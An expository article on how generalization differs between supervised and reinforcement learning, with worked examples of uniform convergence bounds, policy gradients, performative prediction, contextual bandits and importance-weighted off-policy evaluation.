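# Generalization in reinforcement learning and in supervised learning: a fixed reward versus fixed samples

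## What do supervised learning and reinforcement learning each optimize?

In machine learning, generalization means performing well on cases that were absent from training. Its setting differs somewhat between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a program learns to map inputs to correct answers from a collection of examples that include the answers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The theory of generalization developed in supervised learning, so the monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) starts there and treats learning from a ready-made data set as the special case of decision making without interaction.

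Recognising a road sign in a photograph is a supervised learning problem. The input is a grid of pixels, the answer is "stop" or "give way", and somebody has labelled several thousand photographs. Driving to the sign is a reinforcement learning problem. The program steers and works the pedals many times a minute, nobody tells it the right wheel angle for each moment, and it gets a reward when the car arrives.

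### Learning from labelled samples

A labelled example is a pair (x, y), here a photograph and its label. A predictor f maps x to a guess f(x), and the class F contains every predictor that the learner may choose, for instance all settings of the weights of one neural network. A loss function scores each guess. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The standard theory assumes that all examples, the n in the training sample S as well as those that come later, are independent draws from one unknown distribution D. Two averages then matter:

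L(f) = the expected loss of f on a new example from D

L_S(f) = (1/n) × the sum of the losses of f on the n examples in S

Supervised learning aims for a low true loss L(f), but the learner can compute only the training loss L_S(f). Empirical risk minimization therefore chooses the predictor in F with the lowest L_S(f). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) defines the generalization gap as L(f) − L_S(f), so the true loss is the training loss plus the gap. If an optimizer can make the training loss low, the remaining problem is to keep the gap small.

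The gap between training loss and expected loss on new photographs can be very large. A lookup table that stores every training photograph with its label, and answers "stop" to everything else, has a training loss of zero but is useless on the road. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that for any sample, there are predictors that fit it perfectly and disagree with each other everywhere else, which is why the learner has to restrict F. The gap concerns new photographs from the same distribution D. Classifying photographs taken in snow after training on summer ones is a separate problem, which Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, calls out-of-distribution generalization.

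### Testing one predictor and choosing among many

Suppose an engineer settles on a predictor f before seeing any of the sample. Its n losses are then independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean L(f), and L_S(f) is an ordinary sample average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, puts the probability that L_S(f) misses L(f) by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

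ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.014. A classifier that mislabels 5.0% of the sample therefore mislabels between 3.6% and 6.4% of all photographs from D, with 95% confidence. This range does not depend on how many photographs there are in the world.

The calculation fails once the engineer picks f by looking at the sample. Suppose there are ten photographs, two possible labels, and 1,024 predictors that each guess by coin toss, so each has a true loss of 1/2. A given predictor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labeling all ten photographs correctly, but the chance that at least one predictor does so is about 63%. If any do, empirical risk minimization will select one of them, with a training loss of 0 and a true loss of 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each predictor separately, but minimizing training loss here selects a predictor for which the sample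 is most misleading.

Uniform convergence repairs the argument by demanding more of the sample. Sterkenburg and colleagues call a sample ε-representative when the training loss and the true loss differ by at most ε for all predictors in F simultaneously, and F has the uniform convergence property if large enough samples are almost always ε-representative, whatever D may be. On such a sample it no longer matters how the learner made its choice. Write f̂ for the predictor that minimizes the training loss and f* for the best predictor in the class. Then

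L(f̂) ≤ L_S(f̂) + ε ≤ L_S(f*) + ε ≤ L(f*) + 2ε.

The outer steps use the representative sample, and the middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest training loss of all. Empirical risk minimization thus comes within 2ε of the best that F has to offer. (The best may still be bad, if F contains no good predictor.)

For a finite class the proof is short. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. With |F| predictors, the chance that the sample misleads about any of them is therefore at most |F|·2·exp(−2nε²), and solving for ε again gives

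ε = √( (ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

Constants aside, the gap is of order √(ln|F| / n), so it grows slowly as predictors are added to the class. With the same 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, going from one predictor to a million raises ε only from 0.014 to 0.030. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, gives the corresponding sample size. A number of samples of order log|F|/ε² is enough to come within ε of the best member of the class. The same samples can be used to evaluate every candidate, which is not always possible in reinforcement learning.

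### When the class is infinite

A neural network's weights are real numbers, so its class F has infinitely many members and ln|F| is not useful. Two other quantities can replace it.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures a class of predictors by the different ways they can label inputs, rather than by the number of predictors. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a sign classifier sees only two measurements of each photograph, redness and roundness, and separates "stop" from "give way" by a straight line in the plane. Although there are infinitely many such lines, the VC dimension is 3, because lines can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. In the bound that Hardt and Recht give, VC(F)·ln n replaces ln|F|. For problems with two labels, a class has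 the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite, a theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues trace to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit noise. To calculate it, we assign each of the n examples +1 or −1 at random with equal probability, find the member of the class whose outputs agree best with these signs, and average that agreement over many random assignments. If the average agreement is low, the class has little capacity to fit accidents of the sample, so a good training score is evidence of a real pattern. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same intuition. Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs that actually occur, whereas the VC dimension is a worst case over all possible inputs, so Rademacher complexity can be small on well-behaved data even when the VC dimension is large.

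Neither measure accounts for modern neural networks. Hardt and Recht describe a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. With the true labels, a network of about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and nearly 86% on new ones, without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting. When the experimenters replaced the labels with random ones, training still drove the loss to zero for the same type of network, but accuracy on new images fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing. A bound that depends only on the model class and the sample size must hold in both cases, so it cannot limit the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new images to less than 90 percentage points. Such bounds are correct but uninformative here, and the supervised theory that reinforcement learning borrows from is itself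 incomplete.

### Learning from reward

The usual formal model of the driving problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (the car's position and speed, and the traffic around it), a set of actions a (moving the wheel and pedals), and a distribution p₀(s) over starting states. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each step also has a reward r, say 1 on reaching the sign and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

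The driver is a policy π, which chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s). If the cameras show only part of the state, the policy has to work from what they show. The policy class Π contains all the policies the learner may choose from, and corresponds to F. An episode τ, also called a trajectory, is one run from start to end, and its horizon H is the number of decisions in it. The return R(τ) is the sum of the episode's rewards. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the tenth decision adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return.

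*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) stresses that reinforcement learning has no teacher. A label gives the right answer, whereas a reward only grades the action the learner took. The reward also often comes late, as in chess, where the result comes after the last move.

Each policy, run in the environment, gives rise to a distribution over episodes. Call it D_π. The goal is to find the policy in Π with the highest expected return,

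J(π) = the expected value of R(τ) when τ comes from D_π.

The symbols Π and D_π follow *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), which compares empirical risk minimization with its counterpart, choosing the policy with the highest average return over n episodes. For a single policy fixed in advance, the two problems behave alike. If the policy is run 10,000 times with returns between 0 and 1, the average return is within 0.014 of J(π) with 95% confidence, exactly as for the photographs. The problems differ because the distribution in J(π), D_π, changes with the policy.

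### The probability of an episode

What the subscript does becomes clear from writing out an episode's probability as a product, one factor for each thing that has to happen:

D_π(τ) = p₀(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × π(a_H | s_H) × p(s_{H+1} | s_H, a_H).

The factors p₀ and p come from the environment, and the factors π come from the policy. (If the rewards are random, their probabilities are also environment factors.) For example, in an episode with H = 2, the car starts at a junction with the sign down the road to the right. The policy turns right with probability 0.8, and the turn succeeds with probability 0.9 because a parked van blocks the way one time in ten. At an amber light, the policy drives on with probability 0.5, and the car then reaches the sign with probability 1. The episode therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.36. If another policy turns right with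 probability 0.5 and is otherwise the same, the probability becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.225, and the environment's factors, 0.9 and 1, don't change.

A learner can exploit this split without knowing how often vans block the road. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the derivation. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and when one differentiates that sum with respect to θ, the environment's terms vanish because θ does not occur in them. What is left is the policy gradient:

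gradient of J = the expected value, over episodes from D_π, of R(τ) × the sum over h of the gradient of log π(a_h | s_h).

In practice the learner runs its current policy, multiplies each episode's summed gradients by the return, averages the results, and moves θ in that direction. With returns of 0 and 1, this makes the actions in successful episodes more likely. The calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities, though they affect which episodes occur.

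Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. Given the prompt, all the uncertainty comes from the policy, so *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the log-probability of a whole answer as the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reward is the score that a checking procedure, called a verifier, gives the finished answer.

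### Whose episodes, and how different are two policies?

Data are on-policy when they come from the policy that the learner is currently evaluating or updating, and off-policy when they come from any other policy. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, an answer that the model produces in round k of training is on-policy in that round, but becomes off-policy if the learner reuses it in a later round, when the model has changed. Off-policy data can also come from human drivers, or from a separate, unchanging "behaviour policy", as in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026). *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026) separates this distinction from whether the learner works from a fixed collection of data (offline) or keeps gathering episodes during training (online).

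How far off-policy the data are depends on how much the two policies differ, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over outcomes x of P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

At the junction, one policy turns right with probability 0.8 and left with 0.2, and the other gives each direction 0.5. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. Exchanging the two policies gives 0.223, so the divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the first allows an outcome to which the second gives probability zero.

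The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio D_π(τ)/D_π′(τ). The divergence between the distributions over whole episodes, KL(D_π‖D_π′), is therefore the sum of the divergences at each decision, averaged over the states that π visits. In the two-decision drive, the policies differ only at the junction, so the total is still 0.193. If they differed by as much at each of ten decisions, the total would be 1.93.

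## What is held fixed in each, and how deep is the difference?

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, supervised learning has a fixed sample distribution D, and the loss on each example depends on the predictor. Reinforcement learning has a fixed reward function R, but the episode distribution D_π changes with the policy. A supervised learner can therefore reuse the same set of examples throughout training, while the usual reinforcement learning methods keep drawing new episodes as the policy changes.

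*Contrast with Supervised Learning*, an older lecture slide by Mansour, makes the same point and adds that a small change in one part of a policy can greatly change the return. If a classifier changes its answer for one photograph that makes up a ten-thousandth of D, its expected loss changes by at most 0.0001. But if a driver changes its action at one junction that every route to the sign passes through, the expected return can fall from 1 to 0, because everything after the junction changes too.

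### One formula for both

Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of a predictor or a policy, and z for one piece of data, which may be a labelled photograph or a whole episode. Both problems are then cases of minimizing

the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Supervised learning drops the θ in D(θ), which leaves the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) under a fixed D. Reinforcement learning drops the θ in the loss, which leaves the expected value of −R(z) under D(θ). (The minus sign is there because losses should be low and returns high.)

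Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, keep both. They study predictions that influence the thing predicted. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also undermine themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a forecast of light traffic that attracts drivers to the road. The distribution map D(·) expresses this influence by assigning to each model θ the distribution of data that results from using that model. In the basic theory, the same model always produces the same distribution, whichever models the bank used before.

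With θ in both places, a model can be best in two ways. It is stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model brings about. It is optimal if its loss on its own data is at least as low as any other model's loss on that other model's data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that optimality is harder to check. Data from one model are enough to show that it is stable, but showing that it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would bring about.

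Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each case has a feature x, equal to +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the outcome will be 1 with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the real effect of the feature and ε is the strength of the feedback from prediction to outcome. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ = ε = 0.2, these values are 0.25 and 0.333. For cases with x = +1, the stable model predicts 75%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%, but its expected loss is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. Its exaggerated predictions move the true probabilities further from ½, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

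Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the ways of lowering the loss into learning, which fits the present data better, and steering, which moves the data to a distribution on which the loss is lower. In the coin example, going from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the present data by 0.007, but steering then lowers the loss by 0.011. Reinforcement learning is all steering by this division, because the returns in a batch of recorded episodes do not depend on θ. Their plain average is the same for every policy, and only a change in the distribution can improve it.

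### When does retraining settle down?

The usual response to shifting data is to retrain. The bank deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the best model to them, deploys that one, and repeats. In the coin example, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, converging to the stable model at 0.25 rather than to the optimal one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions:

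- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. Moving θ by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd, in the "earth mover's" distance, which measures how far one has to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is γ-strongly convex. As a function of θ, it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ.
- The loss is β-smooth. Moving a data point by a distance d changes the gradient of the loss by at most βd, and the gradient changes with θ at a similarly limited rate.

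If ε < γ/β, retraining approaches a single stable model from any starting point. Two models a distance d apart produce data distributions that differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the expected loss differ by at most βεd. The loss has curvature of at least γ, so the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. In the coin example, each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance.

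Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 0 if θ is at least ½ and always 1 if θ is smaller. In this simplified version of the light-traffic forecast, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever because no stable model exists.

Reinforcement learning's fixed reward is also an assumption. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets the policy change both the rewards and the transition probabilities, as a self-driving car may change how pedestrians behave. The reward then depends on θ, as the samples already do. The paper's simplest example has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the policy picks *a* with probability q, the reward is ½ − εq for *a* and ½ + εq for *b*. Always picking *b* is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per decision. Picking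 *a* with probability ¼ raises the average to ½ + ε/8, because picking *a* some of the time increases the reward for *b*.

### The policy gradient

If the reward contains no θ, what does a learner adjust? The policy gradient in the previous section gave the answer for whole episodes, but the step that makes it work applies to any distribution. Write p_θ(z) for the probability of z. Then

J(θ) = the sum over z of p_θ(z) × R(z)

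gradient of J = the sum over z of [gradient of p_θ(z)] × R(z)

= the sum over z of p_θ(z) × [gradient of log p_θ(z)] × R(z).

The last line holds because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. This step turns the sum back into an expected value under p_θ, which the learner can estimate from samples. The gradient of log p_θ(z) is called the score. Only the probabilities are differentiated, and the reward just multiplies the result. The reward can therefore come from something that has no derivative, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a physical robot and a pass-or-fail verification rule as examples. The method predates modern reinforcement learning, and *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces it to work on simulation in the 1960s.

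When θ is in both places, the gradient has two terms, as Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, show:

the expected value of [gradient of ℓ(z; θ)] + the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) × [gradient of log p_θ(z)].

In supervised learning the second term of the gradient is zero, and in reinforcement learning the first term is zero. Leaving out a term that isn't zero leads the learner to the wrong value of θ. In an example from the same paper, the loss is zθ and the average of z is a₁θ + a₀. With a₁ = 1 and a₀ = −0.8, the expected loss is θ² − 0.8θ, which is lowest at θ = 0.4. The first term is θ − 0.8, which is zero at θ = 0.8, so a learner that follows only this term stops there, with an expected loss of 0 instead of −0.16.

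The second term is much easier to estimate in reinforcement learning because the score involves only the policy's probabilities, which the learner computes itself. A bank has no formula for how its customers will react, so Izzo and colleagues have to assume a general form for the data distribution and estimate its response to θ by comparing several past deployments.

The score averages to zero over p_θ. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives this from the fact that probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every return therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged but can make the estimate less noisy. Lee shows that, for a similar reason, rewards received before an action contribute zero on average to that action's term, so the term needs to include only the rewards that followed. Lee also notes that the plain estimate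 is unbiased only when the current policy collected the episodes.

### A one-step example

Suppose the learner makes one decision, where action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives a reward of 0. The policy chooses action 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the sigmoid function. The expected return is p, so its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01.

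The gradient is small at p = 0.01, and the samples are a poor guide to it. The score of action 1 is 1 − p, so an episode in which the learner happens to choose action 1 contributes 0.99. An episode with action 0 has a return of 0 and contributes nothing. On average, 99 episodes in 100 carry no signal. To bring the standard error of the estimate down to a tenth of the gradient takes about 9,900 episodes. (With a baseline of 0.01, each failed episode contributes 0.0001, which is not much better.)

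A supervised learner would have a label marking action 1 as correct. With the usual loss, −ln p, every example pushes θ upwards with strength 1 − p, or 0.99. This is a hundred times the reinforcement learner's average push, but part of the advantage comes from the choice of objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two gradients. Maximizing ln p instead of the expected reward p divides the gradient of p by p. A supervised learner that maximized its expected accuracy p would also have a gradient of 0.0099, but it would get exactly that from every example, while the reinforcement learner gets 0.99 in about one episode in a hundred and nothing in the rest.

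The same paper proposes recovering some of the difference by averaging the scores over only the successful episodes. With batches of 100 episodes at p = 0.01, this raises the expected push from 0.0099 to about 0.63. It does not reach 0.99 because 37% of such batches contain no success, and those produce no gradient. In tests on mathematical reasoning, the method used sampling at test time up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO, a common way of training language models by reinforcement. Much of the signal's weakness on hard problems thus comes from what the learner maximizes. But when a batch contains no success, no choice of objective can give the learner the right answer.

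### How much of the contrast is bookkeeping?

One task can fall on either side of Wang and colleagues' contrast. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) trains image classifiers in both ways. In the reinforcement version, the image is the state, the classifier samples a class as its action, and the reward is 1 if the class matches the label. Leaving aside the extra random guesses that the experimenters add for exploration, the expected reward is

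the expected value of [1 if a = y, otherwise 0], when (x, y) comes from D and a comes from π(· | x)

= the expected value of π(y | x), when (x, y) comes from D.

In the first line, the reward is fixed and the policy is part of the distribution. In the second, the distribution is fixed and the policy is inside the average, where a loss function would be. The two lines are equal for every policy, so what counts as fixed depends on how we write the problem.

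Similar approaches work for longer episodes. One can multiply each return by an importance weight, the ratio of the episode's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, or draw all the random noise in advance, as Wang and colleagues later do. The boundaries between whole fields also depend on how one describes the problem. Perdomo and colleagues correctly describe reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction, with the policy as the model and the visited states and actions as the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues, also correctly, describe performative prediction as a special case of a Markov decision process, in which deploying a model is the action and the distribution map is the transition.

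But rewriting a formula does not supply missing data. To compute π(y | x), the learner has to know y, the action that would have earned the reward. If it sees only the reward for the class it sampled, it can estimate the first line, but after a wrong guess it cannot evaluate the second. Similarly, importance weights provide no information about episodes that the old policy never produces.

### Two differences that remain

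Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, ask whether the two fields differ fundamentally or only in how the problem is formulated. They find that any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by treating low loss as high reward, but that the reverse is impossible in general. For tasks with several decisions, they give two main reasons. The reward and next state do not show which action would have been correct, and the distribution of states depends on the learner's own actions. I will call these partial feedback and state-distribution shift.

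Partial feedback forces the learner to explore. One can check the label "stop" by itself, but a driver who takes only one of two roads cannot learn which is faster, however often they take it. To find out, the driver has to try the slower road at some point.

Contextual bandits have this difficulty without the other. They are decision problems with a horizon of 1. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives the example of choosing treatments for a series of patients. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) formalizes the problem by starting each round with a draw from a fixed distribution D, independent of earlier rounds. The draw consists of a context (the patient's details) and a loss for each of K actions (how badly each treatment would turn out). The learner sees the context, chooses an action and learns only that action's loss. The treatment a doctor prescribes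 to one patient doesn't affect which patient comes next.

Partial feedback alone moderately increases the amount of experience a learner needs. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010) shows that matching the best of a given set of policies takes only K times as much experience as supervised learning for the same accuracy and confidence, where K is the number of treatments to choose from. This is roughly what one would expect, because a learner that picks treatments at random sees the result of any particular treatment in one case out of K. With five treatments, a problem that needs 10,000 fully labelled patients would need about 50,000. *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) places this setting half-way between supervised learning and full reinforcement learning.

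State-distribution shift begins when there is a second decision. In the two-decision drive of the previous section, the right turn succeeds nine times in ten, so a policy that turns right with probability 0.8 reaches the amber light in 72% of its episodes, and one that turns right with probability 0.5 reaches it in 45%. A policy that always turns left never reaches the light, so we can't learn from its episodes, however many we collect, whether it is better to stop there or drive on.

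Performative prediction has the opposite combination, a shifting distribution with full feedback. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) relies on the learner knowing its own loss function, as a bank does. After deploying one model, the bank can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same customers, but it does not know which customers the other model would have brought in. The paper's algorithm uses these scores to rule out bad models without deploying them, and its total excess loss depends mainly on how strongly the deployed model changes the data. If the model does not change the data at all, one deployment is enough to compare all models, apart from sampling error. A bandit learner would get only the deployed model's score, so it would have to keep trying others.

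| Setting | Does the learner find out how its other options would have done? | Do its choices change the cases it meets? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Yes, the label fixes the loss of every possible answer | No |
| Contextual bandits | No, it sees the result of the chosen action only | No, contexts come from a fixed distribution |
| Episodic reinforcement learning | No, it sees the rewards of the actions taken only | Yes, each action affects the next state |
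| Performative prediction | Yes, for any model, but only on the data that the deployed model produced | Yes, the data respond to the deployed model |

In episodic reinforcement learning, the two difficulties compound. If a car turns right at a junction, the learner doesn't observe the reward that turning left would have brought. It also doesn't observe the junctions further along the left-hand road, each with its own choices and rewards.

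## Why can one data set not test every policy?

A learner can score any number of classifiers on one set of labelled photographs. A photograph's label doesn't depend on which classifier in F makes the prediction, so each photograph contributes to the estimated loss of all of them. Chaudhry and Ren call this data reuse the key enabler of generalization in supervised learning. Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

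Recorded drives are less useful because they do not contain the roads that a policy that turned differently would have reached. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) explain in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* that two policies may quickly disagree about which action to take, after which the episodes of one are of little use in judging the other. Testing the policies separately therefore takes a number of trials proportional to |Π|, whereas a supervised learner needs a number of examples proportional to only ln|F|.

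### A union bound with a hidden factor

Wang and colleagues prove a bound for policies, their Lemma 1, that looks just like the supervised one. If Π is finite and all returns lie in a range of length c, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all policies in Π at once,

| average return of π over n episodes − J(π) | ≤ c × √( ln(2|Π|/δ) / 2n ).

As with predictors, the proof starts from a bound for each single policy and extends it to the whole class with the union bound.

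Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the tolerated error is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and there are 1,024 candidates. Then ln(2 × 1,024/0.05) is 10.62, and solving for n gives 10.62/0.02, or 532 after rounding up. All 1,024 classifiers can be tested on the same 532 labelled photographs, but each of the 1,024 policies needs its own 532 episodes, because the average return of π has to come from episodes that π itself produced. The policies therefore need 532 × 1,024, or about 545,000, episodes in total.

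This factor of 1,024 is easy to miss because it does not appear in the formula. Wang and colleagues introduce n as the training budget, but choosing the policy with the highest average return requires n episodes from every candidate. The logarithm in the formula accounts only for the risk that a policy's average is high by luck. It raises the number of episodes per policy from 185, which is enough for one policy fixed in advance, to 532. The rest of the increase in total episodes comes from collecting data for every candidate.

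The proof allows policies to share data, because the union bound doesn't require the episodes of different policies to be independent of each other. If a single set of episodes were a fair sample for every policy in Π, 532 episodes would again be enough.

### A lock with ten steps

In the worst case, an episode from one policy is almost useless for judging the others. An example is a combination lock that takes ten decisions, each either left or right. One sequence opens the lock and gives a reward of 1. All other sequences give 0, and the learner gets no hint before the end. Let Π contain one policy for each sequence, so that it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

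Random play opens this lock once in 1,024 episodes on average, and needs about 3,070 episodes for a 95% chance of opening it at least once. Trying the sequences in order is faster, taking about 512 attempts on average. Both approaches become impractical as the lock gets longer. A twenty-step lock has 1,048,576 sequences, so random play opens it about once in a million episodes.

Now suppose that a teacher labels the correct action at each step. Each label rules out half of the remaining policies, so ten labels leave only the right one. Without labels, a failed attempt at the lock rules out only one of the 1,024 policies. Ten is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024, so the lock fits the general pattern that the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the policy class, while the number of separate trials needed grows with the size itself.

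### Random episodes as a shared data set

There is nevertheless a way to test every policy on the same episodes. The learner picks every action uniformly at random from the A available actions and records N episodes. To evaluate a deterministic policy π, it then goes through the recording and keeps the episodes in which π would have taken exactly the actions that the random player took. The estimate is

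Ĵ(π) = (A^H / N) × the sum of the returns of the episodes that agree with π.

The factor A^H is an importance weight, the ratio of an episode's probability under π to its probability under random play. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derive it in a few lines. Write U for the policy that plays at random. Since the environment's factors cancel, only the H action factors matter, and each of them is 1/A under random play. Under π it is 1 if π agrees with the action and 0 if it does not. The weight is therefore A^H for an episode that agrees throughout and 0 for any other. Averaging the weighted return over random play gives

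the sum over τ of D_U(τ) × [D_π(τ) / D_U(τ)] × R(τ) = the sum over τ of D_π(τ) × R(τ) = J(π).

The estimate is thus unbiased, even when the environment is random and the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. The policy that collects the data must, however, give some probability to every action that π might take, as random play always does. Jiang and Xie (2025) call this a coverage condition in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

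In 10,240 random attempts at the lock, the right sequence comes up about ten times. Each success counts as 1,024, so the estimated return of the right policy is about 1. The estimate for every other policy is exactly 0.

A given policy agrees with a random episode with probability 1/A^H, so one episode tests |Π|/A^H policies on average. For the lock this is 1,024/1,024, or one policy, which is no better than running the policies one by one. The method helps when policies react to what they observe, because Π can then be much larger than the number of action sequences. If a million driving policies each make ten two-way decisions, a random episode tests about 977 of them, whereas a labelled photograph would test all of a million image classifiers.

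### The price of agreement

Kearns and colleagues instead estimate a policy's return with the plain average over the episodes that agree with π. (They also have a method that branches on every action, which needs a simulator, but collecting random episodes does not.) The episodes that agree with π have exactly the distribution D_π, as if π had produced them, so the usual bound applies to them. But with two actions, only one random episode in 2^H agrees on average, so the learner has to record about 2^H times as many episodes as it will use.

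For the weighted estimate, the same cost appears as variance. Let X be the weighted return of one random episode, with returns between 0 and 1. X² contains the squared weight A^(2H), but the weight is non-zero only with probability 1/A^H. Hence

the expected value of X² = A^(2H) × (1/A^H) × the expected value of R² under D_π ≤ A^H.

For the right policy in the ten-step lock, the variance is 1,024 − 1 = 1,023, so the standard deviation is about 32, while the true value is 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 102,300 random episodes, whereas running the policy once would show that it opens the lock.

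Turning this variance into a guarantee takes some care. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of X, which is A^H, and the number of episodes it requires grows with the square of the range. For the lock this would be a factor of about a million. Jiang and Xie use Bernstein's inequality instead, which takes account of the variance as well, and the factor falls to A^H. (Agarwal and colleagues also state the A^H rate, but the proof in their draft uses only the range, which by itself gives A^(2H).) Combined with the union bound, this means that

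N of order A^H × ln(|Π|/δ) / ε²

random episodes are enough to estimate the returns of all policies in Π to within ε at once.

The table shows this calculation for ten two-way decisions, again with an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05. The last column uses the standard constants in Bernstein's inequality.

| Candidates | Labelled examples, if the task were supervised | Episodes, testing each policy separately | Random episodes, shared by all policies |
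|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 532 | 545,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 million | 876 | 876 million | 3.7 million |

For 1,024 candidates, a shared data set needs more episodes than separate tests, partly because the number of episodes that agree with a policy varies by chance. For a million candidates, separate tests need more than 200 times as many episodes as the shared set. But with twenty decisions instead of ten, the shared set for a million candidates would need 3.8 billion episodes, more than separate tests would.

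Chaudhry and Ren regard the A^H guarantee as a real generalization result because it does not depend on the number of states. The learner can find a nearly best policy in Π without having seen most of the states. Π can also be infinite. With two actions, a policy is a yes-or-no function of what it observes, so its class has a VC dimension. Agarwal and colleagues note that this dimension can replace ln|Π|, as it does for classifiers, but the factor A^H remains.

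Testing a policy can take less data if the data comes from something other than random play. Jiang and Xie show that C^H replaces A^H if π never gives an action more than C times the probability that the data-collecting policy gives it. With C = 1.1, the factor is 2.6 for ten decisions but about 13,800 for a hundred. To keep the factor constant as episodes get longer, C − 1 has to shrink roughly as 1/H. Old episodes are therefore a good test only for policies close to the one that produced them, and the longer the episodes, the closer the policies have to be. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon.

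### Could a cleverer method avoid the exponential?

Importance weighting often wastes data. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment with one state and two actions. If each episode has twenty decisions and actions are chosen at random, an episode contains about ten tries of each action. A moderate number of episodes is then enough to estimate both average rewards, and from these the learner can calculate the return of any policy. The importance-weighted estimate for a deterministic policy uses only about one episode in a million, because it treats each sequence of actions as a separate case and ignores that they all pass through the same state.

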